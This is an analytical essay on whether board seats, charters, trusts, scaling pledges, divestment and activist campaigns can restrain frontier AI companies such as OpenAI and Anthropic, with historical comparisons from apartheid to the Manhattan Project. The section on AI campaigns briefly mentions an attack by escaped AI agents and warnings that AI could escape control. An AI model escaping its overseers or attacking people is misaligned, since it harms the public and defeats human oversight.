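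Investors who own shares in several of the rivals could avoid this problem. Broccardo and colleagues find that their result still holds when shareholders vote on all their companies at once, and index funds already own shares in most of the large listed firms that build or finance frontier AI. If concerned shareholders were a majority in all of those firms, they could in principle ask each one to take the same precaution. They would still have no votes in closely held private companies, few in Chinese ones, and little chance of outvoting controlling founders.

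Workers may have more influence by leaving than shareholders have by selling. Broccardo and colleagues note that a boycott by workers resembles one by customers and has more effect when the workers are hard to replace. Other investors will buy unwanted shares at a tiny discount, but a company can't replace a leading AI researcher so cheaply. Nobody has tested this with an experiment like Heeb and Kölbel's, and the OpenAI departures of 2024 had mixed results.

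Hartzmark and Shue's finding suggests that denying AI companies money could make them less careful. A company short of capital might cut safety research first, since it costs money now and pays back later, just as a struggling cement maker puts off cleaner equipment. That would be a serious objection for anyone who wants the same AI built more carefully. Someone who mainly wants it built later might accept less careful companies for a while if the industry also grew more slowly, but so far investors have shown little sign of being able to slow even the oil companies.

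## Do board seats, charters and written pledges hold under pressure?

Shareholders mostly have to persuade a company's leaders. A safety-minded actor who joins early can ask for stronger forms of influence, such as a board seat, a charter that puts safety above profit, or a written promise to stop under stated conditions. These are meant to work when persuasion fails, so the best evidence comes from cases where someone tried to use them.

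### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. OpenAI was still a small non-profit, and $10 million a year was perhaps a third of its spending. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was already advising Open Philanthropy and sharing a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

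The board seat gave Karnofsky one vote and let him see the company's plans. While he held it, OpenAI adopted a charter promising to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to start helping it. OpenAI also created a for-profit subsidiary, took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and began selling access to GPT-3. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife helped found Anthropic.

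Board discussions were private, so outsiders can't tell what Holden Karnofsky changed. He may have won stricter terms for OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, which capped investors' returns and stayed under the non-profit's control. But Open Philanthropy's bargaining power shrank quickly, because it had already committed its money when Microsoft invested 33 times as much. The charter's promise to help a rival has never required OpenAI to give anything up. OpenAI decides which rivals count as aligned and how close they are to building AGI, and nobody else can make it keep the promise.

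The grant's main effect may have been indirect. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and voted to dismiss Altman two years later.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board was unusually strong on paper in 2023. The non-profit's directors controlled the whole company, had no duty to maximise investors' returns, and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. OpenAI had advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

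On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. It offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. The board asked Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic under his leadership, and he declined.

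The directors had the legal right to refuse to reinstate Altman, but Microsoft could then have hired most of OpenAI's staff within a week. Microsoft already had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the same people would have gone on building similar models at a company with no safety-minded board.

The board failed partly because it gave employees almost no explanation while they were deciding whom to support. Toner later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. If they had said so at the time, more employees might have sided with them. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and, by OpenAI's account, found that concerns about product safety were not the cause. So the episode mainly tested whether a board could remove a popular chief executive.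 But a board that ordered a halt to a dangerous project would also threaten employees' jobs and shares, and would probably face similar resistance.

### What two attorneys general won from OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a company that the non-profit would no longer control. Investors who had put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. Under a later deal, SoftBank could cut a $40 billion funding round to $20 billion if the restructuring didn't happen.

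The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop the plan, because they enforce the rule that a charity's assets must serve its purpose. Former employees and civic groups urged them to act. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, and directors deciding safety questions may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI committed to the two attorneys general on these points. The restructuring also benefited investors by removing the cap on their returns.

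This is better evidence of counterfactual influence than anything the 2023 board achieved. OpenAI had announced the opposite plan and had billions of dollars at stake. The officials who opposed that plan had legal power, and no rival could make them irrelevant by hiring OpenAI's staff.

The new directors may still be weak. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, which Altman selected, according to Fortune (2026). Fried, a critic of the arrangement, told the magazine that these directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He doesn't expect them to do "anything crazy" soon, but he thinks a governance structure has to work for decades, under successors who are not yet known. He cites Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that kept an independent board to protect its social mission when Unilever bought it, and later fought Unilever over that mission.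 OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, but Fried considers this change less important than it looks.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders reportedly sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that Google create an ethics board and ban military use of their technology. Google never named the board's members. The founders then spent years negotiating for legal independence. They considered a structure like a non-profit's because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Senior Google executives were to oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

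DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned it, supplied its computing power and covered its losses, and in 2019 Google's parent group wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. DeepMind could not leave Google, although individual researchers could resign. In 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI group and put Hassabis in charge of both, which gave him authority over more of Google's AI but ended DeepMind's remaining separation from the company. The founders needed an enforceable agreement before the sale, while Google was still trying to buy DeepMind.

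### Anthropic's public benefit status and its trust

Anthropic's founders chose their safeguards early. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against a stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, gives this purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

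This status gives directors legal cover to sacrifice profit but rarely forces them to. Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance these interests, and courts leave directors wide discretion. In a listed company, those who sue must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by one of the company's models can't sue on this ground unless they own enough shares.

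Anthropic therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents as the company's main innovation. The trust has five seats, and Anthropic designed it so that trustees have no financial interest in the company. They choose their successors, serve renewable one-year terms, and hold a special share that lets them elect most of the board.

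The trust acquired this power in stages. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, according to the business ethics professor Kingston. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The seat was still empty in early October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), pointed out that the chief executive broke ties. For more than four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the shareholders' directors, though the trust could have fixed this by filling the seat.

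Anthropic originally included what it called failsafe provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. An earlier charter set one threshold at 85 percent of the voting shares, excluding the trust's own, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. By September 2026 the charter had no such override, and loops inferred that any remaining mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Four days before the S-1 appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block major decisions under rules nobody outside had seen.

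The trustees' expertise has also changed. The original five included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who left in 2024. Kingston thought that by mid-2026 the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but loss of control over AI less well. The current four are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

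### What survived the public listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company kept its public benefit status and its trust, and gave its seven founders a new share of their own.

| Who holds the shares | What they control | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|
| The trust (Class T) | Election and removal of four of seven directors | No expiry date |
| The founders together (Class F) | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors | When fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days |
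| Public shareholders, and founders through their ordinary shares (Class A) | The other 49.9% of that vote | No expiry date |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | Votes on certain limited matters | Not a general vote at any time |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | No vote except where the law requires one | Shares usually gain votes when sold to an unrelated buyer |

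Anthropic warned public shareholders in the filing that they generally can't change the result of any vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). They get a say mainly when most founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, because its votes then follow the split among Class A shareholders.

So investors can no longer override the trust by themselves, but the founders and employees together may be able to, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. This arrangement protects the trust from shareholders who want faster growth, but much less from founders and staff who are convinced that Anthropic must win the race, which was the danger Coxon described when he resigned. Each founder also has a large financial stake, about 240 million ordinary shares worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November.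 They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would still leave each of them more than $4 billion.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They work through the directors they choose, two of whom, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Nasdaq usually requires an independent nominating committee, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. The trustees must notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Amodei will therefore know in advance who is joining the body meant to check her.

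Anthropic also planned for the founders' departure. Once the founders' special share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. If the trust's share passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors will still have to follow the public benefit provisions. There is no public record of the trust's directors overruling the founders, so these arrangements are untested.

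### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's most specific promise was its responsible scaling policy. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels according to how much harm they could do. Each level required certain safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic also committed itself to pausing if its models' capabilities outran its safety procedures. In the original wording, which PC Gamer reprinted, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

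The policy did change how Anthropic released models. In May 2025 the company put Claude Opus 4 under its third level because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. That level required filters on dangerous questions and tighter security for the model's weights. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the policy so that security at that level no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. The original requirement may have been unrealistic, but Anthropic relaxed it just as it was about to apply.

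Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the company's commitment to pause alone when safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund call it the most significant update to the policy so far. It separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it plans to do itself. It also introduces a roadmap of safety goals, regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, and procedures for outside experts to review those reports. An appendix covers how competitors' behaviour will affect what Anthropic does. TIME reported that the company would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

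Anthropic had a serious defence. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that a single company would struggle to meet the requirements of the highest levels. It had hoped that governments would act, but they mostly hadn't. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and weak regulation. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Keeping the old rule would also have misled people if Anthropic was never going to obey it.

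Critics answer that the pledge mattered only because Anthropic might one day want to break it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. He reports that many people now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. Some critics also say Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them to treat the policy as a firm commitment.

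The critics' argument is stronger when the pledge is used to justify joining the race. Anthropic's whole case for entry assumed that less careful rivals would press ahead. It made the pledge knowing this, then gave competition as a reason for withdrawing it. Anyone who joined or funded the company because of the pledge was relying on it to hold despite that competition.

The new version may still be more useful to outsiders, because detailed reports and outside reviews should make a dangerous decision easier to notice. Under the old policy, Anthropic largely judged for itself whether it had met its own standards. But a reviewer who finds serious problems can no longer point to a rule that requires Anthropic to stop training, and the competitor clause leaves the company to judge both its own lead and the size of the risk.

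The timing also kept this from being a clear test of the trust. Under the policy, the board approved changes after consulting the trust. Anthropic dropped the pledge seven weeks before it announced that the trust's appointees made up a majority of the board. The trustees may have agreed with the change or lacked the votes to prevent it.

### Who can leave, and who can enforce

OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 because staff could move to Microsoft and take much of the company's value with them. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem. If its directors ordered a year's halt to training and the founders refused, Google or OpenAI would hire researchers who wanted to keep working, and the halt would slow Anthropic more than the rest of the field. The trust's best hope is that many employees joined because they were worried about AI and might stay for a halt they believed in, especially if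 the directors explained the danger better than OpenAI's did.

Suppliers could also put pressure on Anthropic without holding any votes. Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in November and could provide another $10 billion of financing, subject to conditions. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts determine what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent, though he found no sign that any supplier had used such rights to influence the company.

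Anthropic's finances give it more freedom than this suggests. About $71 billion of its contractual commitments falls due in the year to September 2027. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion, and the share sale added about $117 billion. Together, these sums could cover that year's commitments more than three times, without counting revenue from existing models. Shareholders who dislike a pause can sell their shares, but Anthropic keeps the money it raised. For now, fear of losing its position is more likely to stop Anthropic from pausing for a year than fear of bankruptcy is.

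The attorneys general succeeded with OpenAI because they could see the proposed change, had legal grounds to oppose it, and didn't depend on the company. Anthropic's pledge had no comparable enforcer. The company's stock market listing helps a little, since it must now disclose more, and anyone with about 22,500 shares meets the threshold for suing over its public benefit duty. A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes further by letting the state fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework. A fine of that size is trivial for Anthropic, but a much larger one would give companies a reason to promise less unless the law also set a minimum.

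## What activists have won from inside and from outside

Unlike an attorney general, most activists have no legal power over the companies they want to change. They have tried joining boards, working alongside managers, shaming companies in public and persuading investors to sell their shares. Their campaigns over apartheid, fast-food packaging and caged hens are old enough to have left a record of what they won.

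### Leon Sullivan at General Motors

Leon Sullivan was a civil rights activist who led a large Black church in Philadelphia. In 1971 he joined the board of General Motors, then the world's largest carmaker, and became the first Black director of a major American corporation. The company made cars in South Africa, where apartheid laws classified everyone by race, denied the Black majority the vote and controlled where Black people could live.

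At his first shareholder meeting, Sullivan publicly opposed his own board by supporting a resolution that called on American companies to stop operating in South Africa. According to The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles*, he said that "the system of apartheid is being underwritten by American industry, interests, and investments". The resolution failed, and Quellen zur Geschichte der Menschenrechte's *Die Sullivan Principles*, a German history of the case, records that he was the only director who supported it.

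The Harvard Crimson's *The Sullivan Principle* reports that by 1975 Sullivan had not persuaded a single company to withdraw from South Africa. He visited the country that year, and suggestions from African leaders he met there led him to try a different approach. In March 1977 he published the Sullivan Principles, a code of conduct for American companies that stayed in South Africa. Twelve companies endorsed the principles at first, and almost 150 had by 1983.

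Under the workplace code, companies were to integrate their facilities, adopt fair and equal employment practices and bring more Black people into management, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rev. Leon Sullivan; His ‘Principles’ Stressed Corporate Fairness to Blacks*. Many signatories desegregated their canteens and washrooms and spent money on training. It is harder to say how much they improved, because a consulting firm graded them largely on self-reported information.

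The code did not change the laws outside the factory. A Black foreman who now ate with his white colleagues still could not vote, and the government still decided where he could live. American companies also employed only a small fraction of South Africa's Black workers. Sullivan recognised the problem, and in 1984 he extended the code to require signatories to work against the apartheid laws. In 1985 he gave South Africa two years to abolish them.

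Opponents of apartheid complained that the code gave companies a reason to stay. Students across the United States were pressing their universities to sell shares in companies that operated in South Africa, and many universities compromised by selling only their shares in companies that hadn't signed the code. A company could therefore protect itself from the students' campaign by signing and making modest changes, such as providing some training and a shared canteen. But the students' pressure also gave companies a strong reason to sign. Sullivan had failed to persuade companies to leave, but he had much more success with his milder request once other people were demanding that they leave.

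In June 1987, after his deadline had passed, Sullivan declared that the code had failed to end apartheid. The Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa* reports that he called on American companies to leave South Africa and asked President Reagan to cut diplomatic relations with it. The Reagan administration replied that the companies' presence was still the best hope for social change. A council of 104 chief executives whose firms had signed the code regretted his decision and promised to keep following the code for as long as they did business there.

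That reply is good evidence for the critics' charge, since the executives went on using the code to justify staying after its author had concluded that they should leave. But it doesn't prove that the code kept them there, because companies had no code to point to before 1977 and still refused to leave. The code probably mattered more in the mid-1980s, when unrest and protest made staying expensive and managers had to defend the decision.

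General Motors had already left South Africa by then. In October 1986 it announced that it was selling its business there, which had been losing money for years, to local managers, who went on making its cars under licence. Sullivan may have contributed to that decision, but the losses gave the company a reason to sell anyway. He served on the board for 20 years, and colleagues who called him its conscience credited him with helping to set up the company's diversity programmes.

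Congress imposed sanctions the same month, overriding Reagan's veto. The law also required American employers with at least 25 workers in South Africa to follow a code much like Sullivan's. He had written his as a voluntary promise ten years earlier, but now companies could no longer decline to sign or rewrite the terms. No one has made Anthropic's scaling policy binding in this way.

### What the boycott did to markets

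By the end of the 1980s, about 150 educational institutions had sold shares in protest against apartheid in South Africa. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), Teoh, Welch and Wazzan examined whether the boycott had done financial damage. If investors expect a boycott to hurt a company, its share price should fall when they learn of it. Part of the research measured how markets reacted to ten important political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008).

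The three economists found little discernible effect on banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. American companies did too little business there for its loss to matter much to their shareholders. The economists also suggested that the boycott mainly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries" (quoted in NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*), much as the models of divestment predict. Welch told a UCLA audience that even a worldwide embargo "still seemed to have zero effect economically" (Daily Bruin, 2014).

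A student in that audience, Sam Appel, answered that divestment is a political tool, not an economic one. Share prices can't show whether he was right, because they don't measure whether the many campus disputes made it easier for a senator to vote against Reagan. The sanctions law did pass after students had campaigned for years.

Lenders did South Africa more immediate harm than shareholders did, because a bank that refuses to renew a loan takes money away from the borrower, and a university that sells its shares does not. In 1985 Chase Manhattan and then other banks stopped renewing short-term loans to South African borrowers, and the government suspended repayment of much of the country's foreign debt. The banks were worried about unrest and about being repaid, though activists had also pressed them for years.

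South Africa repealed its main apartheid laws by 1991 and held its first election open to all races in 1994. Strikes and revolt at home did far more to end apartheid than the conduct of any American company, so neither Sullivan's code nor the boycott deserves much of the credit.

### McDonald's gives up foam

In the late 1980s McDonald's sold its burgers in hinged polystyrene foam boxes. EBSCO's *McToxics Campaign Begins* describes a grassroots campaign, McToxics, that recruited schoolchildren to oppose the boxes. The Environmental Defense Fund, a group of scientists, lawyers and economists, instead contacted the company in 1989, and the fund's researchers eventually formed a joint task force with senior McDonald's officials, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mac Attack on Solid Waste*. The fund took no money from the company.

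After three months of joint work in 1990, McDonald's announced it would drop the foam. Shelby Yastrow, the executive in charge of environmental affairs, said the fund's staff had "kept our feet in the fire" until the company found an alternative (Los Angeles Times, *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages*). Other fast-food chains had used paper for years, but McDonald's had 11,000 restaurants, and suppliers would rush to make whatever it wanted to buy.

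The insiders also found waste that the protesters could not have seen. The Environmental Defense Fund's *McDonald’s saves billions cutting waste* explains that nearly 80 percent of the company's waste came from food preparation and supplies behind the counter. Replacing every foam box would therefore have left most of the waste in place. Over the next decade, the joint plan removed more than 300 million pounds of packaging, recycled a million tons of cardboard boxes and cut waste by 30 percent. These are the partners' own figures.

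The Environmental Defense Fund also says that these changes cost nothing extra. That made the plan easy to accept and for competitors to copy, but the plan fails the test of whether McDonald's gave anything up. The fund helped the company make changes that suited it once somebody had worked out how. Karnofsky hopes to do the same for AI by finding safety measures cheap enough for a competitor to adopt. This method helps little when a precaution remains expensive.

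Years of protest over waste had made the foam box an embarrassment for McDonald's, so the company already had a reason to want a respectable way out when the fund arrived. Without the protests, it might have politely declined to form a task force. The Los Angeles Times' *Ecologists Wooed McDonald's Quietly* pointed out that others had argued with the company about waste for years with less success, but this doesn't show that cooperation worked where protest had failed.

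### Cage-free eggs, promised and delivered

Animal welfare groups have relied much more on threats. In a typical cage-free campaign, a group asks a food company to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. If the company refuses, the group runs protests and advertisements against its brand until it agrees. Groups in many countries coordinate through the Open Wing Alliance, so a multinational can face protests in several places at once.

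This has produced many pledges. The Baja Post's *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled* (2024), a press release from the alliance, counted nearly 2,600 worldwide and 1,199 companies that had completed the switch to cage-free eggs. The Humane League, an animal welfare charity, later published a higher rate of fulfilment, but the rate dropped after a large group of pledges fell due at the end of 2025. Polanco (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Tactics In Practice*, written for the research group Faunalytics.

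| Pledges counted | When counted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free, due by the end of 2023 | 2024 | 89% |
| Cage-free, due by the end of 2024 | July 2025 | 92% |
| Cage-free, due before 2026 | February 2026 | 64% |
| Better Chicken Commitment, due before 2026 | February 2026 | 6% |

The counts may not cover the same companies, but the fall is too large for that to explain all of it. Most American companies had chosen 2025 as their deadline, and some of the biggest gave up as it approached. Walmart blamed its customers and suppliers. Kroger soon followed, and Target blamed bird flu and the price of eggs. A percentage of companies also doesn't account for how much each one buys, so a small restaurant chain that keeps its promise counts as much as Walmart.

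The Better Chicken Commitment covers birds raised for meat. Companies that sign it promise, among other things, to use slower-growing breeds, which makes every pound of chicken more expensive. Campaigners got these promises with similar methods, but companies have kept hardly any of them. Campaigners could embarrass companies that refused to sign, but years later it was cheaper for companies to break the promise than to keep it.

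Even so, hens' lives have changed a good deal. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026) reports that 48 percent of American laying hens now live outside cages, up from 10 percent a decade ago. That increase amounts to more than 100 million hens in a flock of roughly 300 million. Eleven states have also banned the production or sale of eggs from caged hens. The pledges and the laws are hard to separate, because a company that has promised to stop buying caged eggs has less reason to fight a ban and some reason to want its competitors to face one.

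Open Philanthropy was already worried a few years into the campaigns, after Marriott and Burger King had postponed their pledges. It noted that the largest American egg producers expected most hens to still be in cages in 2025, and slightly more than half were. It also cited an estimate that the campaigns had affected 12 to 160 years of hen life per dollar spent. So a campaign can be a very good use of money even if companies fall well short of their promises.

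Judged by cost to the companies, the campaigns achieved more than the McDonald's partnership, because these eggs are more expensive and most companies would otherwise have kept buying the cheaper ones. The campaigns also needed far more policing, and anyone who wins a written promise from a company will probably have to keep checking it for the next ten years. Advocates publish report cards on which companies have kept their pledges, and The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026) names the American companies that are overdue.

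### How militants affect moderates

The students who wanted every company out of South Africa may have made Sullivan's code look reasonable. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, in which a militant group changes how people treat the moderates in the same movement. The effect can help the moderates if people compare the two groups and find the moderates sensible, or hurt them if people don't distinguish between the groups.

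It is hard to tell from history which of these happens, because groups often turn militant in response to how well the moderates are doing. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) therefore ran two online experiments for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In the first, 1,116 people read about an invented animal rights group. Depending on the version, the group wanted either kinder farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group and rated it.

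The second experiment repeated this with 1,656 people and two climate groups. The militants in this version damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

| Rating of the peaceful second group | First group peaceful | First group militant |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Identification with it, animal rights (7-point scale) | 4.09 | 4.44 |
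| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The militants slightly increased support for the peaceful group, by about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers vary) in both experiments. Support for the militants themselves fell much more. In the animal rights experiment, violent tactics lowered it from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss about four times as large as the peaceful group's gain. Support for the movement's wider aims did not change.

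Support for the moderate group depended on the militants' tactics rather than their goals. A militant group that wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, instead of phasing them out over 15, did not clearly raise support for the moderates. In both experiments the moderates gained most when the militants used violent tactics for a moderate goal, though that pattern could be due to chance.

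Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a positive result, because people read about the two groups one after the other and almost inevitably compared them. In real life, opponents of a movement will try to persuade the public that both groups are the same, and the effect could shrink or reverse. Willer and Feinberg, working with Chloe Kovacheff, had earlier found in six experiments described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business that extreme protests made people identify less with causes that included animal rights and opposition to Donald Trump.

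Later work only partly replicates the result. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about protests. In a British experiment with 485 people, about a university's cuts to sustainable catering, the presence of militants raised support for the moderates. In an American experiment with 455 people, about fracking for gas, it lowered support for the militants instead.

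A real protest gave more encouraging results. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after found that those who became more aware of the group also grew more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. This evidence has the advantage of coming from a real protest and real groups, but nobody assigned people at random to hear about the protest, so other causes are possible.

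### The campaigns over AI

Team Human, the largest current attempt to press the AI companies from outside, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported its launch in October in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. They work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* lists online video makers with more than 300 million combined subscribers, including the engineer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt.

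That total double-counts people who follow more than one channel, and subscribers haven't signed anything. But using someone else's audience does get campaigners heard. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million.

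Team Human gets much of its authority from the companies it wants to slow down. It says on its website that the heads of all four leading AI companies have called for a slowdown and that more than 1,300 of their employees have asked governments to make one possible. A warning that AI might escape control is harder to dismiss when it comes from the people building it than when it comes from a video maker. The digital rights group Fight for the Future is warier of this testimony. Its *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) accepts the executives' warnings but rejects the idea that their industry can regulate itself.

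The insiders need the outsiders too. As of 28 July, 533 of the 1,134 people who had signed the employees' letter worked at Anthropic. Amodei also signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). With Amodei's signature on it, the letter is hardly a protest by his employees against him. It asks for government action, so the companies don't have to do anything until a government acts, and politicians are more likely to act if voters demand it.

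Simpson and colleagues' results suggest that Team Human won't make the companies' own proposals look moderate just by asking for more. Its goal is ambitious, but its tactics are a petition and some videos, and in the experiments only militant tactics had that effect. The moderates gained little from those tactics and the militants lost a lot, which is a reason for caution about using them. The campaign Johnston described against people who warn about AI could also make the public blame every critic for what a few of them do. Nobody has yet tested whether these effects occur in the debate over AI.

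Cage-free campaigners had an easier job in one respect, because they could ask one company for one change by one date. "Slow down AI" is a demand on governments, and no single company can meet it. The signatories also want different things. Of the creators who signed Team Human's statement, one mentioned the attack by escaped AI agents in July, another the environment and a third misinformation. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has support from trade unions, Christian leaders and Progressive Democrats. Such a coalition can get a politician's attention, but its members may disagree about which offer to accept.

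In September six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They have now agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Campaigners can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will need help from insiders to learn what the auditor was allowed to see and whether anyone acted on the findings.

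The accord could also become, like Sullivan's code, a set of decent practices that companies cite as a reason to carry on. Sullivan at least set a date for judging his code, and he said publicly that it had failed. Insiders who support the audits could set a similar test now by naming the findings that would make them ask their own company to stop.

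## The atomic scientists who joined a weapons race to prevent a worse outcome

Many of the scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. That gave them a test as clear as Sullivan's deadline for when to stop, because they could have stopped once they learned that Germany wouldn't. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Joseph Rotblat was the only one to leave on moral grounds when that became clear. The project is the closest historical case to building AI for fear of who else might build it, and Altman used its name in 2015 when he proposed what became OpenAI.

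### A rival that had already dropped out

The Hungarian émigré physicist Leo Szilard wrote the letter that Albert Einstein signed in 1939 urging the United States to start work on a bomb. Other émigrés in Britain also warned of a German bomb. In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, Wellerstein (2015) finds these fears reasonable until 1942, when the two sides had made similar progress. In June of that year Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the Germans' work but assumed that their physicists were as good as his own. The warning also helped him argue for a faster American programme.

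At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and that nobody else was likely to build one either. They carried on with small-scale research. The Americans moved from research to production just as the Germans gave up on building a bomb.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had told the Americans that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this conclusion as final while there were definite possibilities to the contrary. By June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was describing the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense. In November, an Allied mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel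 Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, who later pointed out that this was eight months before the first American test.

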